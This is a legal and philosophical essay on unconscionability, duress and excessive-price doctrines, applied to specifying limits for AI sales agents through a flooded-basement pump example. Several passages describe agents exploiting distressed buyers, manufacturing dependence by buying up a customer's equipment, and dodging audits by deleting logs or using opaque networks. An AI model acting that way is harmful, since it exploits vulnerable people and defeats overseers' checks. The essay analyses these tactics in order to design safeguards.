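Australian courts can also find that the way a business operates is itself unlawful. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law bans unconscionable conduct in trade, and it can apply to a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

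Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses. Under a loan scheme, the government paid the college directly, and any student still enrolled on a cut-off date owed the government the fee plus 20%. The college used to phone new students to check their enrolment, and it withdrew inactive students before the cut-off. These controls reduced the risk that people would go into debt, sometimes because of misconduct by recruiters, for courses that didn't suit them or that they didn't know they had joined. The college removed both controls in September 2015 and enrolled students without them until December. Lavan, a law firm, reports that the college's revenue from the loan scheme rose by 225% between August and September.

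The college appealed partly on the ground that it had not intended these risks to come about, but it lost. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* emphasizes that the finding against the college didn't require evidence that the decision makers wanted students to be harmed. Knowledge still mattered for individual liability. The court's summary of the joined appeals, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), explains that Mr Wills, an executive of the parent company, was liable because he knew the essential facts and took part in the conduct.

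Some of the judges drew on "systems intentionality", a theory that Elise Bant has developed, partly with Jeannie Paterson. Under this theory, a company's state of mind is both revealed by and embodied in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses (Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). A court can therefore establish what the company knew or intended without finding an employee who knew or intended it. In Justice Gordon's words, "Corporations 'think' and act through systems". According to Bant, Justice Edelman reasoned similarly but separately, and two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. *Rethinking Public Responsibility* also applies the theory to automated decisions, using the example of Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2020. Ministers and senior officials blamed mistakes and ignorance, but Bant argues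 that the scheme itself suggests a more culpable state of mind.

In the case of the estimating seller, systems intentionality means that a company intends to charge flooded people more if it installs a formula that raises prices as a flood becomes more likely. It can't defend itself by pointing out that the formula never mentions harm.

The trained seller is a less clear case, because the college had removed controls that it knew were protecting students, while the seller's company may never have had any. Cheong and Zou would extend the approach to companies that recognize a risk of exploitation and fail to guard against it. They describe an algorithm that gives poorer customers worse terms because its data links certain traits with a willingness to pay more or a reluctance to complain, though no executive planned this. They also argue that the statute requires no knowledge at all. That goes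 further than *Productivity Partners*, where the college knew the risks well, and they note that courts still give weight to a culpable state of mind.

The statute might help the pump buyer in another way, because a claim under it may not require a special disadvantage. The buyer thinks clearly and so probably has none. JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight* notes that the High Court hasn't decided whether a special disadvantage is required, but that the Full Court of the Federal Court has accepted that it isn't.

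For the older judge-made doctrine, Cheong and Zou propose a broader kind of constructive knowledge. A court would ask whether a reasonable company deploying this sort of system, and aware of current standards for managing AI risks, should have foreseen that the system would impair a class of users' ability to protect their interests. It would no longer ask whether the company knew about a particular customer's weakness. Failing to add safeguards could then count as exploitation. Their example is a travel insurer whose constantly updated model sets premiums unpredictably and leaves no usable record of why. Australian courts would have to move away from *Kakavas* to adopt this approach.

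The proposal covers both pump sellers. The company knows that some callers will have flooded basements, that those callers will pay more, and that it is rewarding the agent only for profit. Anyone can predict the likely result from these facts before the first call, so the proposal doesn't require the company to foresee a particular flood or understand what its network has learned.

It would need some changes, however. The relevant class should be callers in urgent need, and the foreseeable harm should be overcharging them, because the flooded buyer's problem isn't an opaque system. Of the safeguards they suggest, explaining the price wouldn't lower it, and an opt-out is little use when only one pump is for sale. Human oversight could help if the human has instructions to lower the price.

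### An objective or an effect

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. Either is enough, and the Act's preamble confirms that the company doesn't have to intend the harm. The preamble also makes some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

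The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) interpret the protected social and economic situations as including extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may also qualify, but troubles that can happen to anyone, such as loneliness, do not. Significant harm can be financial, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and the victim's vulnerability. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that uses advertisements for predatory financial products to target people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty.

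The ban took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. No fine or court ruling under article 5(1)(b) appears to have been published so far, so the guidelines remain the main evidence of how it would apply.

Both pump sellers would probably be acting legally under it. A flood can happen to anyone, so a flooded basement is unlikely to count as a specific social or economic situation. Overpaying by $1,050 could be significant harm for a very poor household but perhaps not for the average homeowner. The high price also may not distort the buyer's behavior, since the same person would have bought the same pump at $450. The phrase "or the effect" is useful to a designer because it covers both the trained seller and the estimating seller, but the list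 of protected groups is too narrow to copy.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor could catch the estimating seller with almost any of these tests, because it records its belief and the formula that turns that belief into a price. But a company could escape tests that depend on such records by deleting the log or replacing the formula with a trained network, and the callers would pay the same prices as before. A prohibition that required proof of a stated belief would therefore encourage companies to use software that is harder to inspect.

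Effects are easier to audit. In a paired test, the auditor can give the agent the same call twice, once with a sign of flooding and once without, and compare the quotes. The test works on both sellers and doesn't require anyone to decide what a neural network knows.

However, a ban on every price difference between flooded callers and others would go too far. Suppose the company pays a driver $80 extra after ten at night and adds it to the price. Flooded callers are more likely to ring at night, so they will pay more on average, but the company is only covering its costs. Courts use the mental element to separate this company from one that raises its prices because people are desperate. With software, an auditor can test for the difference directly by changing only the sign of distress and keeping the hour, the driver and every other cost the same. If the price goes up, the agent is responding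 to distress, whatever its records contain.

Paired tests would miss a seller that quotes $1,500 to everyone, because both calls would get the same price. Charging everyone that price is the more profitable policy if more than one caller in eight is flooded. The adapted *Quoine* question, whether the people who accept this price would be mostly distressed, covers this case. The auditor could answer it by following up with a sample of buyers. A company that keeps the price after seeing the answer can't plausibly say it didn't know whom it was charging.

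The specification therefore doesn't need to require a predatory state of mind or a minimum level of belief. It should forbid the agent to raise its price because a buyer is distressed, or to ask an excessive price that mostly distressed buyers would accept, with "excessive" defined by a separate test. The company should be responsible for whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if it didn't test. This rule is close to Cheong and Zou's proposal, and it keeps companies from benefiting by not testing. It will sometimes hold a company responsible for a tactic that its developers didn't expect the agent to learn. That is harsh, but the company, unlike a person with a flooded basement, can test the agent before it starts selling.

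## Telling wrongful pressure from hard bargaining

Any seller who names a price puts some pressure on the buyer, who must pay it or go without. Contract law can't treat all such pressure as wrongful, so courts use the doctrine of duress to separate improper threats from hard bargaining. Duress looks like a promising model for limits on an AI agent because courts can check its elements one at a time: an improper threat, the lack of a reasonable alternative, and agreement caused by the threat.

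The hardest step is deciding whether the threat was improper. Section 176 of the *Restatement* treats some threats as improper even if the resulting deal is fair:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort
- a threat of criminal prosecution
- a threat to bring a civil lawsuit, made in bad faith
- a threat to breach the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract with the victim

More threats count as wrongful if the resulting deal is unfair. These include threats to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefit to the person making the threat, and threats that work better because of earlier unfair dealing.

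The causation step is easier for victims to satisfy. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that the test is subjective, so it doesn't matter if the victim was unusually timid. If the victim is an AI buying agent, an auditor could rerun the negotiation without the threat and see whether the agent still accepts.

### Threatening to break a deal

In the clearest cases, someone threatens to withhold what they already owe. In *Austin Instrument, Inc. v Loral Corporation* (New York Court of Appeals, 1971), Austin had agreed to supply 23 of the 40 gear parts for Loral's $6 million Navy radar contract. It stopped deliveries because it wanted to supply all 40 parts on a second contract, and Loral had offered it only those on which it was the lowest bidder. Austin also demanded higher prices, even for parts it had already delivered. Loral could not find another gear supplier in time, and it later sued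 to recover the price increases, about $22,250.

Loral lost in two lower courts before winning by four votes to three. The majority explained that threatening to break a contract is wrongful but is duress only if the buyer also has no other supplier and no adequate remedy in court. The dissenters thought the trial court was entitled to believe Austin, which said it had made no threat and had only asked Loral to accommodate the usual vacation at Austin's factory. The seven judges disagreed even though they had the full record and the majority called the case "classic".

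Loral also waited a year to ask for its money back, until three days after Austin's last delivery, because it feared another stoppage. An agent that learned from refund requests would have received none during that year and learned that the tactic worked.

The buyer applied the pressure in *Rich & Whillock, Inc. v. Ashton Development, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 1984). Rich & Whillock, a new excavation company, agreed to grade a site for $112,990, with any rock to cost extra. When the company hit rock, the developer's contractor told it to carry on and bill for the work. The contractor paid $190,363.50 without complaint, then refused to pay the final bill of $72,286.45. The excavators said they would go broke. The contractor offered $50,000, "take it or leave it", and told them to sue if they wanted more. The excavators signed, calling it blackmail, and later recovered the remaining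 $22,286.45. The court accepted that hard bargaining and reasonable settlements of good-faith disputes are desirable, but the trial judge had found no real dispute over this bill.

An agent looking for suspicious price increases would have blamed the excavators, who were the victims. Their total bill was more than twice the original price, but the increase was legitimate because the contract allowed for it.

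Courts have also stopped this kind of pressure without using duress. Whitney's *Case brief* reproduces much of the opinion in *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902). Workers agreed in San Francisco to sail to a remote Alaskan cannery and fish for the season, for $50 plus two cents for each red salmon. Soon after they arrived, they stopped work and demanded $100 instead of the $50. The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery, the season was short, and it couldn't find replacements, so its superintendent agreed. The company later refused to pay the increase and won in court because the workers had promised nothing new in return, which lawyers call a lack of consideration.

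A machine could easily apply the consideration rule, but an optimizing agent could easily get around it by adding a cheap hose to the pump and calling it a new deal. The workers also claimed that the company had given them defective nets. The trial judge didn't believe them, partly because a company with so much at stake was unlikely to supply bad nets. If they had been right, the same demand in the same words might have been a fair response to the company's breach.

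These cases support a fairly clear rule that an agent must not seek better terms by threatening to withhold something its principal already owes. The agent can check what is owed against a contract. The rule needs an exception for genuine disputes, but the agent shouldn't be able to create a dispute just to qualify.

### Threatening something lawful

Blackmail shows why a list of illegal acts isn't enough to identify wrongful pressure. Reporting a crime is lawful, but demanding money not to report it usually isn't. The threat may also be implicit. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a bank discovered that a man had forged his father's signature. Its representatives told the father that they couldn't agree to stifle a prosecution and that conviction would mean transportation for life. The father took on the debt, and the House of Lords refused to enforce the agreement. Software that checked only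 for explicit threats would probably have missed this one.

The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) dealt with lawful threats between businesses. Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on the only airline that flew there directly from the UK. It said the airline owed it commission, and its main claim was for over £1.2 million. In September 2012, the airline gave notice that it would end their contract and cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The contract allowed both steps. The airline then offered to restore the tickets under a new contract if Times Travel gave up its claims. The airline refused to let a Times Travel director take away a draft to get legal advice. Times Travel signed, and later sued to undo the agreement.

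All five judges ruled for the airline but agreed that a lawful threat can occasionally amount to duress. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found that English courts had accepted this in two situations. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative to extract a benefit. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a position where they have to drop it.

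Lord Hodge's examples of such maneuvering included a shipowner who broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. The owner promised a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customers didn't look for another ship. When time was short, the owner refused to provide the substitute unless they gave up their claims. He thought the airline had done nothing comparable. Cutting the tickets was a "hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power", which was not enough on its own to make the pressure wrongful.

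Lord Burrows proposed a different test for demands to drop a claim. The threat is illegitimate if the party making it deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and doesn't genuinely believe it has a defense. He thought the airline had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its ticket allocation, and that the airline won only because the trial judge had not found bad faith. Lord Hodge would have ruled for the airline even if it had known it owed the money.

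Neither test is easy to give to an agent. "Reprehensible" leaves the main decision to a judge. Lord Burrows's test is more precise, but it depends on whether a party honestly believes in its defense, and Lord Hodge pointed out that lawyers often give their clients a percentage chance of success. An agent that gives its defense a 30% chance doesn't clearly believe or disbelieve in it. It could also avoid bad faith by never checking whether its principal owes the money.

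### Worse off than what?

A proposal is usually considered a threat if it would make the other person worse off and an offer if it would make them better off. This requires a baseline, the situation to compare the proposal against. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick considered two baselines. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* calls them the predicted baseline (what would normally happen) and the moral baseline (what ought to happen).

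The same proposal can be an offer on one baseline and a threat on another. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* illustrates this with a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with another day of beatings, but a threat compared with what the owner is morally required to do. In another example, an addict's usual dealer, who sold drugs for $20, is in jail, and a new dealer will supply the drugs if the addict beats someone up. On the predicted baseline this is an offer, though an immoral one. The same proposal from the old dealer would have been a threat, because the addict could have expected to pay $20.

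Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. A flooded buyer who knows the shop normally charges $450 might then reasonably call the $1,500 quote a threat. But if the seller has no duty to sell to that buyer, the quote is an offer when judged against the moral baseline.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives an account based on rights. A proposal is coercive if it leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to accept, and accepting leaves them worse off than they have a right to be in relation to the person making it. Suppose a lifeguard demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer. Paying is better than drowning, but the lifeguard already owes the swimmer a rescue, so the proposal is coercive. If a passing boater with no duty to help made the same demand, it would be an offer on this account. Someone who thinks the boater also has a duty to rescue would call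 that demand coercive too.

The pump seller faces the same problem. Suppose it tells three flooded callers that a pump costs $1,500 tonight and that it won't deliver for less. The first caller has never dealt with the company. The second reserved a pump yesterday at $450. The third pays for a maintenance plan that guarantees emergency equipment at the list price. The company is threatening the second and third callers, because it proposes to withhold something it owes them. It is probably just making the first caller an offer. An agent can't tell the threat from the offer by the wording, the price or the severity of the flooding.

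According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer considered several baselines useful, with the choice among them depending on what is at issue. A designer has to build that choice into an AI agent beforehand, whereas a person can make it case by case.

### Who has the right to enforce the deal

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, try to explain what makes pressure improper without relying on the victim's state of mind. They borrow two cases from philosopher Tom Dougherty. A customer wants to get into a struggling club's VIP area. In one case he threatens to stop coming, and in the other to spread false rumors. Either would cost the club $1,000, and the owner gives in both times. The pressure is the same, but only the threat to spread rumors undermines the owner's consent.

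Their explanation is that someone who obtains consent improperly loses the authority to enforce the resulting contract. But a victim who fails to use an adequate legal remedy may lose the right to cancel the contract. What counts as improper depends on the relationship. Businesses may push each other hard, whereas a trustee may put almost no pressure on a beneficiary. Sellers must not use high-pressure tactics on consumers or exploit their lack of sophistication. This suits the designer of an AI agent in one respect, because the designer can control the agent's conduct more easily than the buyer's state of mind.

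Kiener and Patterson also object to requiring that a victim of duress have no reasonable alternative. If giving in is almost as bad as refusing, refusing may be reasonable, yet the victim is still under duress. They use Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, which is how much worse refusing would be than giving in, and coercive burden, which is how bad the two options are when added together.

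The pump example shows how an agent could misuse a measure of pressure. Suppose refusing the pump would lead to $1,500 of flood damage. The coercive pressure is then $1,050 at a price of $450 and zero at a price of $1,500, so an agent instructed to minimize coercive pressure would raise its price.

The burden rises with the price, from $1,950 to $3,000, but it also includes damage that the seller didn't cause. Someone who faces $3,000 of damage and gets a free pump has the same $3,000 burden as someone who faces $1,500 of damage and pays $1,500 for the pump. A limit on the burden could stop the agent from helping the people with the worst floods.

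A harder problem is that Kiener and Patterson's own example seems to conflict with their principles. A manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfill a government contract, and its regular supplier, which has one in stock, demands five times the usual price. Kiener and Patterson call this "paradigmatically coercive". But the supplier didn't break the machine, and they don't mention any contract that fixed the price. They also argue that dire circumstances alone can't amount to duress, and that a supplier can legitimately negotiate for more when the parties first make a contract. By those principles, the supplier's demand seems legitimate.

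One way to reconcile these claims is to say that a regular supplier owes its customer something like the usual price. That may be right, but then the case turns on a duty that the general theory doesn't supply. A pump seller charging a stranger more than three times the ordinary price may owe no such duty. The theory probably protects a homeowner more than a restaurant, because the standard for consumer sales is stricter, but the agent often can't tell which of them is calling.

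### Finding, worsening and creating distress

A seller can find someone already in distress, make their distress worse, or create it. The law of duress deals much better with the second and third cases than with the first. Kiener and Patterson describe *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a dispute over a painting whose owners had sold it under oppressive conditions to reach safety. The court rejected the duress claim because the buyer hadn't caused those conditions.

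Wertheimer gives a reason for this limit. Nobody wants cancer, but people who have it need to be able to give valid consent to surgery. Likewise, people with flooded basements need to be able to make binding contracts for pumps. This is a good argument against canceling every such contract, but it doesn't show that the seller should be free to charge $1,500.

The table applies the doctrine to four versions of the pump sale. In each, no other pump can arrive in time once the seller makes its demand.

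| What the seller does | Is it duress? |
|---|---|
| Finds a stranger with a flooded basement and quotes $1,500 | Probably not |
| Buys the hardware store's last pumps that afternoon, then quotes $1,500 | Uncertain; buying stock is normally lawful, and Lord Hodge tolerated lawful uses of monopoly power |
| Says a pump is on its way, waits until the store closes, then demands $1,500 | More likely, especially in America, because the earlier deception makes the threat work |
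| Reserves a pump for the buyer at $450, then refuses to deliver it for less than $1,500 | Very likely, if suing later wouldn't prevent the damage |

Some arguments favor protecting the stranger too. Refusing to sell would hurt the buyer and earn the seller nothing, which seems to fit one of the *Restatement*'s descriptions of an improper threat when the resulting deal is unfair. But its official commentary accepts that an ordinary offer implies a threat not to deal on other terms. In England, Lord Hodge thought a monopoly supplier could demand a premium from another business, and Lord Burrows thought that refusing to supply goods without payment was plainly not duress.

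The UK Supreme Court did mention a 1903 case that resembles the pump sale. A ship's captain in an emergency had accepted a tug captain's extortionate terms, and the court in that case drastically reduced the payment. But Lord Hodge warned that the decision might depend on special rules of maritime law. If the pump seller merely quotes $1,500, a claim of duress would therefore probably fail.

### A baseline the agent can move

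An agent can't work out what people are entitled to from records of how people have behaved. If a company has charged $1,500 during every flood for ten years, an agent trained on its sales will predict $1,500 and may treat a quote of $1,400 as generous. The agent would be making the slave owner's mistake of treating a long history of mistreatment as an acceptable baseline. A database of contracts would help with callers who have a reservation or a maintenance plan, but it couldn't settle whether a seller owes anything to a stranger, as Dagan and Dorfman believe and Richard Epstein denies.

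An agent that plans ahead can also change the baseline before making its demand. Suppose a property manager owns two pumps. The agent buys them for $500 each, more than they would cost new, and offers to rent pumps to the manager for $40 a night when needed. Either side can end the agreement with a month's notice. The agent gives notice just before the rainy season, and when a building floods, it offers to sell the manager the same two pumps for $1,500 each. It makes $2,000, not counting rent. A monitor that compares each proposal only with the manager's situation at that moment would classify them all as offers, not threats. In one simulated business, a model has already planned to make a rival dependent on it in a similar way.

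One fix is to use the manager's situation before the agent first got in touch as the baseline. The manager then had two pumps, so the final demand clearly leaves them worse off. This baseline would help Times Travel little, because it had built almost its whole business on selling the airline's tickets. If the two companies had never dealt with each other, it might have had no business to lose. A manager can also become dependent without any wrongdoing. They may sell the pumps because a rental company is cheap and reliable, and that company may later have to raise its prices because its costs go up.

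The law professor Elhauge argues for a "contrived-threat test" for changes to contracts. A threat is contrived if the person wouldn't have carried out the threatened act without the opportunity to threaten it. Applying the test to people requires guessing what they would otherwise have done, but the company can rerun an agent's plan with the later price increase disabled. If the agent's new plan leaves out the manager's pumps, it was probably buying them to create dependence. To forbid this, the specification can ban any step that is worthwhile only because it leaves the counterparty with fewer alternatives.

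However, the test would prohibit too much if it were applied to first-time sales. The pump seller would rather accept $450 than lose the sale, so its refusal to sell for less than $1,500 is contrived. The same is true of almost anyone who holds out for more than the lowest price they would accept, including a homeowner selling a house. To forbid the $1,500 quote without forbidding ordinary bargaining, the designer has to decide what price a stranger with a flooded basement is entitled to, and duress law doesn't set that price.

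## Deciding how much advantage is too much

Unconscionability law comes closer than duress to setting a price for the flooded buyer, because it lets a court examine the terms of a deal as well as how the parties reached it. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American model provision, doesn't mention price. But in *Jones v. Star Credit*, the New York Supreme Court (1969), a trial court despite its name, held that the section covers price, because no other term matters more in deciding whether a deal is unconscionable.

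The buyers in *Jones* were on welfare and had agreed to pay a visiting salesman $900 for a freezer with a retail value of about $300. Credit charges, insurance and tax raised the total to $1,234.80, and charges for extra time to pay raised it to $1,439.69. The judge gave the most weight to the gap between $300 and $900 but warned against reducing the section to "a mathematical ratio formula". The judge also considered the buyers' poverty, which the seller knew about, and thought the price itself showed that the seller had knowingly taken advantage of them.

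By then the buyers had paid $619.88. The judge canceled the rest of the debt but let the seller keep that money, so the buyers still paid more than twice what the freezer was worth. A designer therefore can't use this remedy to determine a fair price.

Other American judges ruled against similar prices in the 1960s, for a vacuum cleaner in *ITM*, home improvements in *MacIver*, a refrigerator in *Frostifresh Corp v Reynoso* and another freezer in *Toker v. Perl*. The buyers in *Frostifresh* had received the contract in a language foreign to them. The appeal court in *Perl* relied only on fraud and expressed no opinion about the price, according to *Toker v. Westerman*, a later case involving the same dealer.

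| Case | Price | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones* | $900 before credit | $300 retail value | 3.0 |
| *Toker v. Perl* | $799.95 | $300 maximum value | 2.7 |
| *MacIver* | $2,568.60 | $959 left after interest and sales commission | 2.7 |
| *Frostifresh* | $900 before credit | $348 cost to the seller | 2.6 |
| *ITM* | $749 cash | $140 cost to the seller | 5.4 |

Some of these ratios compare the price with the seller's cost, and others compare it with the retail price. A price of 2.6 times the seller's cost is much less extreme than 2.6 times the retail price, because the retail price already includes a markup. The $1,500 quote for the pump is 5 times the seller's cost but 3.3 times the ordinary price of $450. Both ratios are in the range that these judges found excessive.

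### Trading bad terms against bad process

Many American courts use a sliding scale, requiring less proof of an unfair process when the terms are worse, and vice versa. The California Supreme Court gave a well-known version in *Armendariz* (2000), a case about employment contracts. The court required some unfairness in both process and terms, but not the same amount of each. Cheong and Zou see the scale as a promising way to deal with unfair contracts made by algorithms.

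An extreme price might be enough on its own to make a sale unconscionable. *Inadequacy of Consideration As a Factor in Determining Unconscionability* (1969), a law review note, interprets *MacIver* that way, although the seller there had also broken a law on disclosing credit charges. Whether the pump sale was unconscionable would depend heavily on its terms. The buyer had no other seller to turn to, but the agent stated the price clearly and did not lie.

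The scale has no units, so an agent can't calculate how much unfairness in the process is allowed at a given price. The scale also makes it easy for an optimizing agent to justify a higher price. The agent could repeat the price, explain it in plain language and offer the buyer an hour to think it over. These steps would make the process look fairer without helping a buyer whose basement is flooding.

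Courts haven't always intervened, even when the terms looked much worse. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949), Eugenia Demotsis borrowed 500,000 drachmae in wartime Greece, where she couldn't reach her money in America. She promised to repay $2,000 plus 8% annual interest. By her account, the drachmae were worth $25, which would make the promised principal 80 times what she received. The trial judge awarded the lender $750 plus interest. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas raised this to the full $2,000 plus interest, because "mere inadequacy of consideration will not void a contract".

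*Batsakis* supports exploiting distress less than it seems to. The trial judge had struck out the part of Demotsis's defense that described her distress, and she didn't challenge that on appeal. The appeal judges therefore decided only whether she had received something of value in return for her promise. They also did not find that the drachmae were worth $25. If they were worth $750, a figure the appeal court thought the trial judge might have had in mind, the ratio was 2.7, the same as for the freezer in *Toker v. Perl*.

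### The German doubling test

German courts are more willing to use a number. Section 138(1) of the Civil Code voids contracts that offend good morals. Before voiding a contract for a conspicuous gap between what each side gives, courts require another circumstance, such as a reprehensible attitude on the part of the side that benefits. But they presume that attitude when the gap is especially large, which for land means that one side's contribution is worth almost double the other's.

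The Bundesgerichtshof (2001), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, applied the test to an 82-year-old woman's sale of land and a house. She received 100,000 marks, a monthly pension and the right to live there for life. The buyers valued these at 224,000 marks in total and the land at 441,660 marks, 1.97 times as much. The court held the sale contract void even though nobody had proved that the buyers knew about the gap.

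The judges reasoned that people rarely agree to such bad terms unless they are in need or something else limits their freedom to decide, and that the other side also knows this from experience. They therefore inferred distress from the price. A pump seller makes the same inference when it asks who would accept its $1,500 quote.

A later Bundesgerichtshof decision (2025) confirms that "almost double" means at least 90% more. With an ordinary price of $450, the presumption would start at $855. The court has drawn similar inferences for loans, brokerage and leasing, so the test isn't limited to land.

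The side that benefits can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that a rich buyer wanted a particular piece of land at any price or for sentimental reasons, that both sides relied on the same faulty valuation, or that the property was unusually hard to value. German courts don't automatically apply the presumption to online auctions. These exceptions would protect a seller whose customer really was a rich pond enthusiast, but the seller would have to prove it.

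For loans, the court uses two limits. According to *Darlehensvertrag* (2011), a decision of its banking division, the gap is normally large enough if the interest rate is about double the market rate or 12 percentage points above it. The doubling limit applies first when the market rate is 5%, at 10%, while the 12-point limit applies first when the market rate is 20%, at 32%. A pump rule could likewise combine a ratio with a maximum dollar markup, so that the permitted profit would not grow without limit on expensive equipment.

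The test resembles *laesio enormis*, an old doctrine that let a party undo a sale made at less than half the true value. The encyclopedia entry *Laesio Enormis* reports that Austria still applies the one-half threshold to both buyers and sellers, while France protects only sellers of real property who receive less than five-twelfths of its value. The drafters of the German code deliberately rejected the doctrine, so German judges have to infer a bad attitude from the price and can't just declare the price too high.

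### Bargains made at sea

Salvage law, which governs the rescue of ships and cargo, is the oldest body of law on bargains made in danger. In 1849, the whaling ship *Richmond* ran aground near the Bering Strait, loaded with oil. Three other whaling ships arrived, and the *Richmond*'s captain auctioned the oil to their captains for a dollar a barrel or less. In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the US Supreme Court refused to treat this as a genuine sale, because there was "no market, no money, no competition". As Stone notes, the court would not let a rescuer "avail himself of the calamities of others to drive a bargain". The buyers were entitled to a reward for saving the oil, and the rest of its value belonged to the *Richmond*'s owners.

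In *The Port Caledonia*, the 1903 tug case that Lord Hodge discussed, a ship was dragging her anchors in a gale and drifting toward another vessel when the tug's master offered help on the terms "£1,000 or no rope". The court awarded £200 instead.

The 1989 Salvage Convention turns this approach into a general rule. Article 7 lets a court annul or change a contract if the parties made it under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable. A court can also do so, with or without such pressure, if the payment is far too large or small for the services provided. If there is no valid price, the court sets a reward under article 13, which lists ten factors. They include the value of the property saved, the degree of danger, the rescuer's success, skill and speed, the time and money spent, the risks taken, and the readiness of the rescuer's equipment. The reward can't exceed the value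 saved, excluding interest and legal costs.

This is a better model for the pump than the freezer cases in one way, because it replaces the bad price with one that still makes the rescue worthwhile. It can also punish extortion. Stone cites Gilmore and Black's leading treatise on admiralty law, which explains that judges reduce the reward according to the rescuer's misconduct. If an honest seller would get $450 for the pump and an extortionate one $350, the honest seller's profit would be $150 and the extortionate seller's $50.

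But a designer shouldn't copy the reward formula. If the pump would prevent $1,500 of damage, capping the price at the value saved would still allow the seller to charge $1,500, the most the buyer would have paid anyway. The factors also include danger and the value saved, so the reward can rise with the buyer's need, and an agent that learned this formula would charge more to save a finished basement than an empty one.

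At sea there are reasons for this. Rescuers usually get nothing if they fail, and the rewards for saving valuable ships help to pay for tugs that spend most of their time waiting. The pump seller, by contrast, gets paid whether or not the pump saves the basement. If it keeps spare pumps for emergencies, it can recover the storage cost through a charge that doesn't depend on how desperate each caller is.

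### What to compare the price with

Every measure of excess needs a benchmark price. The obvious one is the ordinary market price, which is $450 for the pump. In the case of the overpriced emergency locksmiths, the courts used a trade association's recommended prices, which varied by weekday and hour (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). Klein (2021) notes in *Betrug und Wucher bei Forderung eines unverhältnismäßigen Entgelts für Schlüsselnotwerkleistungen* that the locksmiths had charged more than twice those prices. Such a list accounts for the cost of working at night but not for the customer's desperation.

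A pump seller could do the same by adding the $80 it pays a driver after ten at night, which would bring the benchmark to $530. It should add this cost after applying any multiplier. Otherwise, doubling the $530 would set the limit at $1,060, and the $80 expense would have raised it by $160.

Alan Wertheimer proposed a different benchmark in *Exploitation* (1996), where a fair price is roughly what informed and unpressured people would agree to in a competitive market. Stone accepts that the law should address people who exploit a lack of market opportunities to get better terms than competition would give them. Stone would also have the law cover disadvantages that come from background injustice, which can persist even in a competitive market.

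Wertheimer's price for the pump depends on which parts of the emergency the designer leaves out. If many sellers had plenty of pumps, competition would push the price toward the $300 cost plus overheads, perhaps below $450. If there were still only one pump and two flooded homeowners bid for it, the price could reach $1,500 without the seller taking special advantage of either. The word "unpressured" suggests leaving out the flood too, but then the only buyers would be pond owners, who would pay at most $450.

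Using cost plus a normal margin avoids this imaginary market. On appeal in *Frostifresh*, the court let the seller recover its cost, a reasonable profit and reasonable charges for delivery, service and credit. To apply this to the pump, the designer needs a figure for the normal margin. *Pearson v. National Budgeting Systems, Inc. Respondents' Brief and Appendix* cites a 1968 Federal Trade Commission study of stores in Washington, D.C. Goods that cost $100 wholesale sold for an average of $159 in general stores and $255 in stores serving poor customers. The first markup would allow a price of $477 for the pump, and the second $765. Part of the difference may reflect the risk of selling on credit, which the judge in *Jones* accepted as a legitimate reason to charge more. But if the designer takes the average from sellers that already exploit their customers, the margin will include what those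 sellers gain by exploitation.

Melvin Eisenberg started from the rescuer's costs in "The Bargain Principle and Its Limits" (1982). In one example, a driver is stranded in the desert with a broken ankle and will die without help. A passing geologist offers a lift to Tucson for $100,000 or two-thirds of the driver's wealth, whichever is more. Eisenberg argued that the usual reasons for enforcing bargains as written don't apply here, and that the geologist should recover the full cost of helping, including lost opportunities, plus a generous bonus to encourage rescues.

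If the pump seller can restock in the morning, tonight's sale costs it $300. If this is its last pump and a pond owner would have paid $450 for it tomorrow, the sale costs the seller $450. The bonus is added to that cost, and Eisenberg gave no formula for it.

The table compares what each approach allows, before any extra cost of delivering at night.

| Approach | Price allowed for the pump |
|---|---|
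| Ordinary market price | $450 |
| Wertheimer's competitive price | Perhaps below $450 if pumps are plentiful; up to $1,500 if flooded buyers compete for one |
| Cost plus a normal margin | $477 or $765, depending on which stores count as normal |
| Eisenberg's cost plus a bonus | $300 or $450, plus the bonus |
| German doubling test | Presumption against the seller from $855; $900 is double |
| Salvage cap | $1,500, if that is the damage prevented |

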